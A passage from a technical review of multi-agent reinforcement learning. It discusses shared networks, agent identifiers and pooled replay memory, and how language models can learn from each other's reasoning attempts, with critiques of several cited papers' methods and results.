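| Both, pooled | A | 100 | 82 | 0.82 |
| Both, pooled | B | 100 | 82 | 0.82 |

If the agents train separately, agent 1 values task A at 0.9 and task B at 0.1, so it has a clear reason to stay with A. If one network trains on their pooled data without agent labels, it values both tasks at 0.82. This is the correct average for the pool, but agent 1 would get only 0.1 by switching to B, because B's high average comes almost entirely from agent 2 choosing B while agent 1 was doing A.

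Both agents now act on the same two values. If a small random error makes the network favour A, both choose A 90% of the time, and they choose different tasks in only 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% of rounds. In the new data, A is rewarded 10% of the time and B 90% of the time. The network then comes to favour B, both agents switch to it, and B is rarely rewarded. A longer memory slows this cycle, but it can't give the agents different roles.

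Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a shared policy can't solve this game. If both agents choose task A with probability α, they choose different tasks with probability 2α(1 − α), which is at most 0.5. Two separate policies can succeed every time, and the paper also shows that policy-gradient training can find such a pair.

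They also prove that methods like VDN and QMIX can't represent the game's payoffs, even with separate networks. VDN shows why. It adds the agents' scores, so it would need

$$
\begin{aligned}
Q_1(A)+Q_2(B)&=1, & Q_1(B)+Q_2(A)&=1,\\
Q_1(A)+Q_2(A)&=0, & Q_1(B)+Q_2(B)&=0
\end{aligned}
$$

The top line adds up to 2 and the bottom line to 0, although both contain the same four scores. With separate networks, agents trained this way could still settle on one of the two good plans if most of their data came from it, and they would then badly undervalue the other.

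### Telling the agents apart

An *agent identifier* is an extra input that indicates which agent the network is acting for. It is usually a list of zeros with a single 1 in the agent's position. With two agents, agent 1 is (1, 0) and agent 2 is (0, 1). The memory has to store the identifier with each transition. In the example, the network can then learn the first four averages in the table instead of the last two. Its estimated value of A is 0.9 for agent 1 and 0.1 for agent 2, and each agent keeps its task.

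Using agent identifiers loses some of the benefit of pooling experience. In a table of values, only agent 1's data would update agent 1's entries, so pooling would not help. A neural network can still reuse across agents what it learns about observations, such as how to recognise a wall.

Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020), in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, prove that one shared policy can do whatever separate policies can if each agent's observations include an identifier. If no two agents ever receive the same observation, a single policy can tell which agent is observing and act as that agent's own policy would. The identifier makes every agent's observations distinct. If the agents' observations or sets of actions differ in size, the designer can pad the smaller ones with blank entries. The proof shows that a suitable shared policy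 exists, but not that training will find it.

Agents don't need identifiers in some tasks. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) found that identifiers made no noticeable difference in two cooperative tasks, one of them a version of Space Invaders in which both players have the same job. In Pong, almost every algorithm with a shared network struggled without identifiers because the network couldn't identify which paddle it was controlling. The exception used a recurrent network, which could infer this from earlier observations.

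### Why identifiers may not be enough

In *HyperMARL*, Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024) tested a game similar to the two-task game. The agents play ten rounds and observe what everyone did in the previous round. An agent earns 1 if nobody else picks its action, and 1/k if k agents pick the same one. A second game rewards all the agents for choosing the same action. The table gives average rewards over ten seeds.

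| Game | Agents | Separate networks | One network | One network with identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose different actions | 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Choose different actions | 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Choose the same action | 2 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Choose the same action | 16 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

In the first game, a single network without identifiers scored exactly what agents earn if they all pick the same action. Adding identifiers closed only part of the gap. In the second game, sharing one network worked perfectly, and separate networks failed badly in the larger team. So neither design is better in general.

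Identifiers did work almost perfectly in a one-round version of the first game, where the agents have nothing to observe. In the ten-round version, Tessera and colleagues found that the shared network did better when it received only the identifier than when it also received observations. With both inputs, updates for different agents pushed the weights in opposing directions, whereas the updates barely affected one another when the network received the identifier alone.

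One remedy is a *hypernetwork*, a second network that takes an agent's identifier and outputs the weights of that agent's policy. All agents still train the same hypernetwork. It performed as well as separate networks in a task where four agents each have to collect a different piece of food, and it also did well where agents should behave alike. These experiments used fresh data rather than a replay memory, so they show the drawbacks of sharing a network separately from the effects of pooling memory.

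Opposing updates may not be the whole explanation. *Single or Multiple Policies for Phase-Structured Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) studied a single policy that has to behave differently in successive phases of a task. Its performance fell as the number of phases grew, and a wider or deeper network didn't close the gap. Measured agreement between the updates fell only to about the level expected of unrelated updates, so the paper concludes that interference was not the main cause.

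Another remedy is to share a network only among agents with similar jobs. In *Scaling Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective Parameter Sharing*, Christianos, Papoudakis and colleagues (2021) first let the agents act at random and put their experience in a common memory. A small model then learns to predict each agent's rewards and next observations from that agent's identity. The method groups agents for which the model makes similar predictions and trains one network per group.

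The table gives the best returns each design reached in three of the tasks. In the landmark tasks, each agent has to find the landmark that matches its colour but can't see its own colour. In the warehouse, each robot earns a reward only for shelves of its own colour.

| Task | Separate networks | One network | One network with identifiers | One network per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks, 15 agents, three colours | −190 | −612 | −221 | −180 |
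| Landmarks, 30 agents, five colours with different sensors | −398 | −1,423 | −948 | −374 |
| Warehouse, eight robots, two colours | 0.28 | 0.55 | 10.35 | 20.88 |

With few colours, identifiers recovered most of the loss, but with five colours and different sensors they recovered less than half, and enlarging the network didn't help. Separate networks did well in the landmark tasks, where rewards are frequent, but learned almost nothing in the warehouse, where they are rare. Grouping combined the strengths of shared and separate networks.

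However, grouping would not solve the two-task game. Its agents have identical rules and rewards, so the method would put them in one group although they need different roles. The 2021 paper acknowledges this limitation.

### A prisoner's dilemma with 900 agents

Weng and Lee, in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied the 900-agent system whose pooled memory covers only 100 steps. The agents sit on a 30 × 30 grid and repeatedly play a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which a pair does best if both cooperate but each player earns more by defecting. Each agent's reward is its average payoff against its four neighbours. A number D between 0 and 1 sets how harsh the game is. With D = 0.25, the payoffs to an agent are:

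| | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 1 | −0.25 |
| Agent defects | 1.25 | 0 |

An agent observes only its own last action and those of its four neighbours, and it has no identifier. It chooses between its two actions with probabilities that depend on their estimated values and on a *temperature*. If the values differ by 0.25, the agent picks the better action 92% of the time at a temperature of 0.1 and 62% of the time at 0.5. The temperature falls steadily during training, and Weng and Lee define exploration strength as the average temperature over the first half of that decline.

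After training, the frequency of cooperation was measured over 5,000 steps, with learning switched off and the temperature set to 0.1, and averaged over 30 seeds. Cooperation fell steadily as exploration strength or D increased. With D = 0.25, it stayed fairly high up to an exploration strength of about 0.2 and then dropped.

Training appeared numerically stable, with value estimates that stayed within bounds and did not oscillate. However, the gap between the values of cooperating and defecting shrank towards zero as exploration increased. The signals for cooperative choices in the network's hidden layer also shrank into small, scattered regions. Cooperation declined in grids of up to 2,500 agents and with different network sizes, discount factors and optimisers. Larger memories increased cooperation at low exploration but did not prevent the decline.

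Weng and Lee conclude that a single shared network cannot keep cooperation stable when many agents explore at once. They call this a failure of representation and argue that neither the payoffs nor unstable training can explain it.

### Is the shared network to blame?

The payoffs are a stronger alternative explanation than Weng and Lee allow. An agent that defects earns D more on that step than one that cooperates, whatever its neighbours do. Cooperating is the better choice only if it makes the neighbours more likely to cooperate later, and neighbours that act largely at random respond less to what the agent does. More exploration therefore makes defecting more worthwhile for the individual, even if D stays the same. Agents with separate networks might learn to defect too, but the experiments don't include them.

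The shrinking value gap fits this explanation. When D = 0.25 and cooperation brings nothing in return, defecting is worth 0.25 more than cooperating. That gap is small beside the value of lasting mutual cooperation, which is 100 with a discount factor of 0.99. But if the gap were zero, agents would cooperate half the time, and for cooperation to fall to 10% at a temperature of 0.1, the gap must be about 0.22. Low cooperation therefore seems better explained by agents learning that defection is worth more than by agents being unable to tell the two actions apart.

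Weng and Lee also ran a test that they describe as greedy, meaning that agents always take the action they value most. But they set the temperature to 1, which by their own formula makes the choices more random. A greedy test would need a temperature close to zero.

Lack of capacity is an unlikely cause. The network has about 770 adjustable weights and has to learn only 64 values, because five yes-or-no observations can be combined in 32 ways. Missing information is a more likely cause, since the same five observations can require different actions at different stages of training.

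Weng and Lee tested this by adding two signals to the observation, much like the fingerprints that help with outdated replay data. The results depended on which signals the network received:

- The current temperature helped a little at low and moderate exploration, but cooperation fell below the original level at high exploration.
- A measure of training progress helped a lot, but only within a narrow range of exploration.
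- With both signals, cooperation stayed stable and even rose slightly as exploration increased.

This is the best evidence that agents sharing one network and one memory can avoid the decline. It is unclear why the network needed both signals, since the temperature falls on a fixed schedule and so already shows how far training has progressed.

The evidence from splitting the network is weaker. In one variant, Weng and Lee randomly divided the agents into ten groups of 90, each with its own network. For each level of exploration, they found the largest D, from 0.10 to 0.40, at which cooperation stayed above a cut-off. This limit fell steadily for the single network. For the ten groups, it fell at first, then levelled off and partly recovered. They interpret this as a sign that less sharing makes cooperation more robust.

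However, they used a cut-off of 0.55 for the single network and 0.15 for the groups, because the groups cooperated far less to begin with. A single-network team that cooperates 50% of the time counts as having collapsed, while a grouped team that cooperates 20% of the time does not. The groups' limit was less sensitive to exploration, but this doesn't show that the groups cooperated more. The single network's higher starting level fits the results of Tessera and colleagues, because mutual cooperation requires agents to act alike.

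Weng and Lee also don't specify whether each group had its own memory. If each had one that held 90,000 transitions, it would cover 1,000 steps instead of 100. If all groups shared one memory, only a tenth of each network's samples would come from its own group. Either arrangement changes more than the number of networks, so separating the effects would require comparing ten networks that share a memory with ten networks that have separate memories.

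In their last test, Weng and Lee changed who plays whom by comparing the grid with three other layouts in which agents have four neighbours on average. A random network and a network of loosely connected modules gave almost the same results as the grid. This contradicts their abstract, where they write that random networks eliminate cooperation. Cooperation stayed low at every level of exploration only in a *small-world* network, which mixes local links with a few long-distance ones.

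They attribute this to the long-distance links, but a random layout normally has plenty of those too. Another possible cause is that agents in small-world networks often have more or fewer than four neighbours, while the observation has room for exactly four.

### Crowds heading for one goal

In *Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yamaguchi (2025) studied how team size affects coordination. Agents move on a square grid towards a single goal. Each earns 1 on arrival and loses 0.005 per step. The experiments covered 19 combinations of grid size (8 × 8 to 32 × 32) and agent density (about 3% to 50% of cells), with 50 seeds each. Teams ranged from 2 to 288 agents.

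Yamaguchi calls the method fully independent Q-learning, but all agents use one network, which trains on a pooled memory of 100,000 transitions and receives each agent's identifier. This is therefore not independent learning in the usual sense, though each agent acts on its own observation and no central critic guides the training.

Yamaguchi rated each combination by two measures. One was the share of test episodes in which every agent reached the goal, and the other was a stability score based on TD-error variance. The results formed three regimes:

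- On small, sparsely filled grids, teams coordinated and training was stable.
- In a fragile middle region, coordination came and went.
- On large or crowded grids, agents jammed and almost never all reached the goal.

Yamaguchi set the thresholds that separate these regimes at the 60th percentile of all the study's results, so about eight of the 19 combinations exceed each threshold by construction. The fragile region consists of the combinations closest to both thresholds, so this method would produce a middle region even if coordination declined smoothly with team size.

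Individual training curves give better evidence of a fragile regime. Coordination rose smoothly with 16 agents on a 16 × 16 grid, but it repeatedly collapsed and recovered with 18 agents on a 24 × 24 grid.

The success measure also becomes stricter as teams grow. If each agent reached the goal 99% of the time, independently of the others, a pair would succeed in 98% of episodes and a team of 288 in only about 6%. Training episodes end once the team's total reward reaches 80% of the number of agents. If test episodes follow the same rule, a large team's episode could end just after four fifths of its members arrive and count as a failure.

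The pooled memory also covers much less time in larger teams. If every agent stores a transition at each step, it spans 50,000 steps for two agents but only about 350 for 288 agents, which is less than two full-length episodes. Yamaguchi didn't vary the memory size, so some of the breakdown in large teams could come from the short time span of the stored data.

Yamaguchi attributes the instability to non-stationarity and tested this by removing the identifiers. Without them, success no longer varied with density, and no coordinated regime appeared. Yamaguchi concludes that small differences between agents cause the whole pattern, because without those differences every agent faces the same environment.

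But an environment that is the same for every agent can still change over time. In the two-task game without identifiers, the agents switch from A to B together, and each one's environment changes completely.

The test without identifiers also covered only the 8 × 8 and 16 × 16 grids, with 25 seeds, and not the 24 × 24 grid where coordination kept collapsing. According to the main text, the variance in the size of the network's updates stayed low and flat. In the appendix, however, the updates were often several times larger without identifiers, and their variance rose steeply.

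The test suggests that identifiers can matter even when every agent has the same goal. Without identifiers, agents that see the same thing make the same choice, so they could block one another on the way to that goal.

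## What happens when language models train on each other's attempts?

Language models that train on each other's attempts can learn more than they would alone, but usually only if they select or correct the attempts they borrow. In several experiments, models that trained on borrowed attempts as if they had generated them performed worse than models that trained alone. The models mostly solve the same problems in parallel, so the results are more informative about the stability of learning than about coordination.

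### How a model learns from its own attempts

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its policy is the probabilities it gives to each possible next token. In a common form of training, the model attempts a question with a checkable answer, and a program gives the whole attempt, called a *rollout*, a reward of 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

*Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, has the model write a group of attempts at each question. It then compares each attempt's reward with the group's average:

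$$
A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}
$$

If two of eight attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct attempt has an *advantage* A of 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. GRPO limits how far each token's probability can move in one update, and training normally discards the attempts afterwards, as SEAC's agents do with their transitions.

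If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This is the rare-reward problem again, and it is the main reason to train a model on another model's successful attempts.

Models can exchange whole groups of attempts or merge their attempts at one question into a single group. Merging causes trouble when the models differ in skill. Suppose a strong model solves a question in six of eight attempts and a weak one in one of eight. Each of the weak model's failures has an advantage of −0.38 in its own group and −0.88 in the merged group, so with merging, training pushes the weak model more than twice as hard away from attempts that are normal for it. Blagoev, Ersoy and colleagues (2026) compared the two arrangements in *F-TIS*, and merged groups gave worse results, mainly for the larger model.

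Training on shared attempts differs from systems such as *MemCollab* (2026) and *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (2026), in which models look up entries in a common store while they work on a task but don't train on them.

### SAPO and its eight models

*Sharing is Caring* (Amico, Andrade and colleagues, 2025) introduced Swarm Sampling Policy Optimization (SAPO). Each model in the group, or swarm, trains separately and sends its attempts to the others as plain text. A model that uses another model's attempt converts the text into its own tokens and trains on it as if it had written it, no matter how unlikely it was to write that text.

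The main experiment used eight copies of Qwen2.5, a small language model with 0.5 billion parameters, and nine types of puzzle, including arithmetic, logic and calendar problems. In each of 2,000 rounds, every model trained on eight questions with eight attempts each, and the researchers varied how many of the eight questions came from other models. The table gives the total reward over all models and rounds.

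| Own questions | Borrowed questions | New questions attempted by the swarm per round | Total reward | Change from no sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 64 | 561.79 | – |
| 6 | 2 | 48 | 854.43 | +52% |
| 4 | 4 | 32 | 1,093.31 | +95% |
| 2 | 6 | 16 | 945.87 | +68% |

With an even split, the models nearly doubled their total reward while writing half as many attempts. However, their training first discarded any borrowed question on which every attempt had earned the same reward, since it would teach them nothing. The models that trained alone could not filter questions this way, and small models often fail a question eight times in a row. Some of the gain may therefore come from the filter. A better control would be a model that trained alone but wrote extra attempts and kept only the questions on which its rewards varied.

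Part of the gain may also come from models formatting their answers correctly. Amico and colleagues had planned a separate reward for correct formatting but dropped it because knowledge of the format spread through the swarm almost immediately.

In a public demonstration, thousands of volunteers trained models on their own computers. The 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models did significantly better in the swarm than alone after about 175 rounds. The stronger 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 models did about equally well either way. These models drew borrowed attempts at random, without the filter, and Amico and colleagues suspect that better selection would have helped the stronger ones.

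### Learning and forgetting in waves

The models that borrowed six of their eight questions improved steeply, lost much of that gain, and then improved again. These swings grew as the share of borrowed attempts rose and were much smaller without sharing. Amico and colleagues say this is because strong models can be made worse by the weaker models' answers they borrow, and because a swarm that borrows many attempts but writes few has a poorer pool to draw from.

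The question counts support the second reason. When each of the eight models attempts two questions of its own, they attempt only 16 new questions per round but train on 64, counting repeats, so on average four models train on each question. The models then tend to make the same changes at the same time, and a bad batch can affect the whole swarm. The experiment didn't separate this effect from that of weaker models' answers.

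Sharing attempts probably made an existing problem worse. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports that a model can forget and swing back and forth even when it trains alone on a fixed set of questions. Training on the same successful attempts in the order they were written caused more of this than training in shuffled order. Replaying successful attempts during training could reduce it. Mnih and colleagues gave DQN a replay memory for similar reasons.

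SAPO worked best when half of a model's training data was its own. That share was also enough for the passive Atari players, but the two systems differ so much that the match may be a coincidence.

### Sharing attempts, rewards or solutions

Models can also share less than whole attempts. Liu, Ram and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models*, compared three levels of sharing:

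- **Data.** The model adds its partner's attempts to its own group and trains on all of them.
- **Value.** The model trains only on its own attempts, but its advantages also take account of the partner's rewards on the same question.
- **Outcome.** If all of the model's own attempts fail and the partner has solved the question, the model also learns to reproduce one of the partner's correct attempts.

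Outcome-level sharing adds one term to the usual GRPO loss. If y* is the partner's solution to question x, the loss on such a question is

$$
L = L_{\text{GRPO}} - \lambda \log \pi(y^*\mid x)
$$

where λ was 0.1. On all other questions, the model trains as it would alone.

When a model trains on its partner's samples, each token needs an importance weight, which is the learner's probability for that token divided by the partner's. Plain GRPO would instead divide by the probability from an earlier version of the learner, so the weight would start at 1 for every borrowed token, regardless of how likely the partner was to produce it.

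Without the correct weight, the maths-trained model Qwen2.5-Math finished at 58% accuracy instead of 69%. Its partner, Qwen3-1.7B, peaked near 54% and then fell to 46%.

Liu and colleagues construct an example in which unweighted sharing pushes the learner in the wrong direction. A question has one right answer and two wrong ones, X and Y:

| | Right answer | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | 33% | 64% | 3% |
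| Partner | 3% | 3% | 94% |

Almost all of the partner's attempts teach the learner to avoid Y, an answer the learner hardly ever gives. Most of the probability taken from Y goes to X, which gains so much that the right answer becomes slightly less likely. The learner's own attempts would have shown it that X is wrong. As with the passive Atari players, another agent's data rarely corrects the learner's mistakes.

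### Models with different vocabularies

Models from different families divide text into different tokens. One might split "algorithm" into "al", "go" and "rithm", and another into "alg" and "orithm". The learner can easily convert a borrowed attempt into its own tokens, but to compute the importance weight, it also needs the partner's probability for each of those tokens, which the partner never calculated.

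When the partner and the learner split a word into different tokens, Liu and colleagues add up the logarithms of the partner's token probabilities for that word and divide the total evenly among the learner's tokens. If the partner's three tokens have log-probabilities of −0.5, −0.2 and −0.3, the total is −1.0, and each of the learner's two tokens gets −0.5. This keeps the word's total correct, but the even split is a guess. The method needs spaces between words, so for Chinese, Japanese and Korean text it works one character at a time.

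This makes the probabilities comparable, but the models still differ. For two Qwen models, about 11% of attempts had an overall weight outside the range 0.8 to 1.2. For a Qwen model and Phi-4-mini, which come from different families, the figure was 70%.

Zhang and colleagues compare the average probability per token that each model gives the whole attempt, instead of matching individual tokens. This works because the models' different vocabularies split the same attempt into similar numbers of tokens. For reasoning of about 700 tokens, the Qwen and Llama counts differed by 4%.

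### Results with equal training

In the main comparison, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen3-1.7B on a set of maths problems. Training alone and all three kinds of sharing used the same schedule and number of attempts.

| What the models shared | Result compared with training alone | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts, with importance weights | Lower average accuracy; the weaker model suffered most | One more full pass over the attempts |
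| Rewards | Equal or better for most of training | None |
| Solutions to questions the learner failed | Equal or better at almost every test | 0.65% of one pass |

The two models' accuracy rose by 16.9 and 21.5 percentage points when they trained separately, and by 17.9 and 25.3 points when they shared solutions. The researchers trained each version once, so the one-point difference for Qwen2.5-Math could be chance. Out of 256 sampled questions, the models borrowed solutions for only seven or nine each.

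Other pairs of models gained more. When Llama and Ministral models shared solutions, their accuracy on several question-answering tests was 10 to 30 points higher than when each model trained alone. Several of the models scored low before training because they had to give answers in an exact format, so part of the gain may come from learning the format sooner, as in SAPO.

Liu and colleagues also trained the models separately, then taught each one its partner's successful attempts. They ended up 8.1 and 6.9 points below models that had only trained alone. This control taught solutions for every question, including those the learner could already solve, and stopped the reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show whether the timing or the choice of questions mattered more.

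### Later results disagree about the best method

Zhang and colleagues also found that uncorrected sharing is harmful. Over seven maths tests, a Qwen3-4B model averaged 63.5% before training, 71.7% after training alone with GRPO, and 58.3% after training with uncorrected sharing. Their method, HACPO, reached 75.5%. It uses importance weights, adjusts each model's expected reward for its skill, and gives more weight to attempts from stronger partners. Over three pairs of models, those trained with HACPO averaged 3.6 points higher than models trained alone on twice as many of their own attempts.

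Jang, Park and colleagues (2026) got different results with HACPO in *Learning Beyond What You Sample*. They tested it on three other pairs, along with Liu and colleagues' outcome-level sharing and a new method called GRAFT. The table shows the change in average maths score, in percentage points, compared with GRPO alone.

| Model | Partner | HACPO | Outcome-level sharing | GRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
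| SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | −1.1 | +2.3 | +4.5 |
| SmolLM3-3B | OctoThinker-3B | −4.2 | −0.5 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | SmolLM3-3B | −4.0 | 0.0 | +2.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | OctoThinker-3B | −2.8 | −0.2 | +1.6 |
| OctoThinker-3B | Qwen3-1.7B | −0.3 | +0.8 | +2.3 |
| OctoThinker-3B | SmolLM3-3B | +0.7 | +1.3 | +1.4 |

Tuning may explain some of the disagreement over HACPO. Zhang and colleagues themselves found that the best strength for one of its corrections depended on which two models were paired. The choice of questions may matter too, since HACPO shares attempts on every question, including those the learner can already learn from on its own.

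GRAFT borrows a partner's attempts only when all eight of the learner's attempts fail and the partner has both successes and failures. It replaces the failed group with the partner's whole group and keeps the advantages calculated for the partner. It drops attempts that are too unlikely under the learner's policy and gives the rest less weight the more unlikely they are. In each round, the learner trains on its own attempts first.

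This selection matters because models fail on different questions. When the two models trained separately, SmolLM3 solved 47.9% of the questions that Qwen3 failed eight times in a row, and Qwen3 solved 18.7% of those that SmolLM3 failed.

When the two models in this pair borrowed only each other's correct attempts, both scored lower than with GRPO alone, so GRAFT's learners seem to need the failures for contrast. Blagoev and colleagues drop borrowed failures that differ too much from what the learner would write, because training against them tends to produce gibberish. This is compatible with GRAFT's result, since GRAFT also removes the attempts that suit the learner least.

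With this filter and capped importance weights, Blagoev and colleagues' models did about as well on the type of problem they had practised as models trained alone. On harder maths problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model improved from 40.6% to 47%, while its 3-billion-parameter partner fell from 57.5% to 54%. This fits Amico and colleagues' idea that weaker models can hold back stronger ones. But in a pair trained for coding, both models improved.

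Jang and colleagues also ran the test closest to a replay memory, in which each model borrowed attempts stored during its partner's earlier solo run. The average gain was 1.8 points, compared with 2.1 with a live partner. But each stored attempt came from the same point in the partner's training, so this doesn't show how useful much older attempts would be. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) suggests that models can learn from their own old attempts. It uses a modified GRPO that collects attempts only four times and makes 1,024 updates after each collection.

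Models can help each other without exchanging attempts. In *Be My Tutor* (Byeon, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), two models that are strong in different sciences give each other feedback, and both improve. *Co-RL* (2026) finds that supervision from a peer keeps rewards informative, while a model that supervises itself reinforces its own errors. A model may therefore learn best from its own attempts when another model judges them.

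### What matches the results from games

Several findings resemble those from small game-playing agents. Sharing everything without correction often hurts, but sharing a few well-chosen experiences can help. The models that shared solutions borrowed them for only about 3% of questions, and SUPER also shared only a small fraction of experiences. Borrowed successes help most when the learner has none of its own, as in SEAC's larger warehouse.

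Sharing attempts is easier for language models in one important way, because a correct solution to a maths problem stays correct whatever the other models do. Borrowed attempts don't go out of date when a teammate changes, so the waves in SAPO can't come from the non-stationarity that affects teams. Souza and colleagues' two separate pole-balancing tasks are a closer comparison than Pursuit. Language models can also select attempts by whether the answer was right, which is a more reliable signal than the sender's TD error.

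Some language models train to act together, but usually as copies of a single model. *DecArena* (2026) trains one policy shared by all the agents in a network, each of which sees only local information. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) trains one model to play every member of a discussion team. Both use parameter sharing, so neither tests whether separate models coordinate better when they train on each other's attempts.
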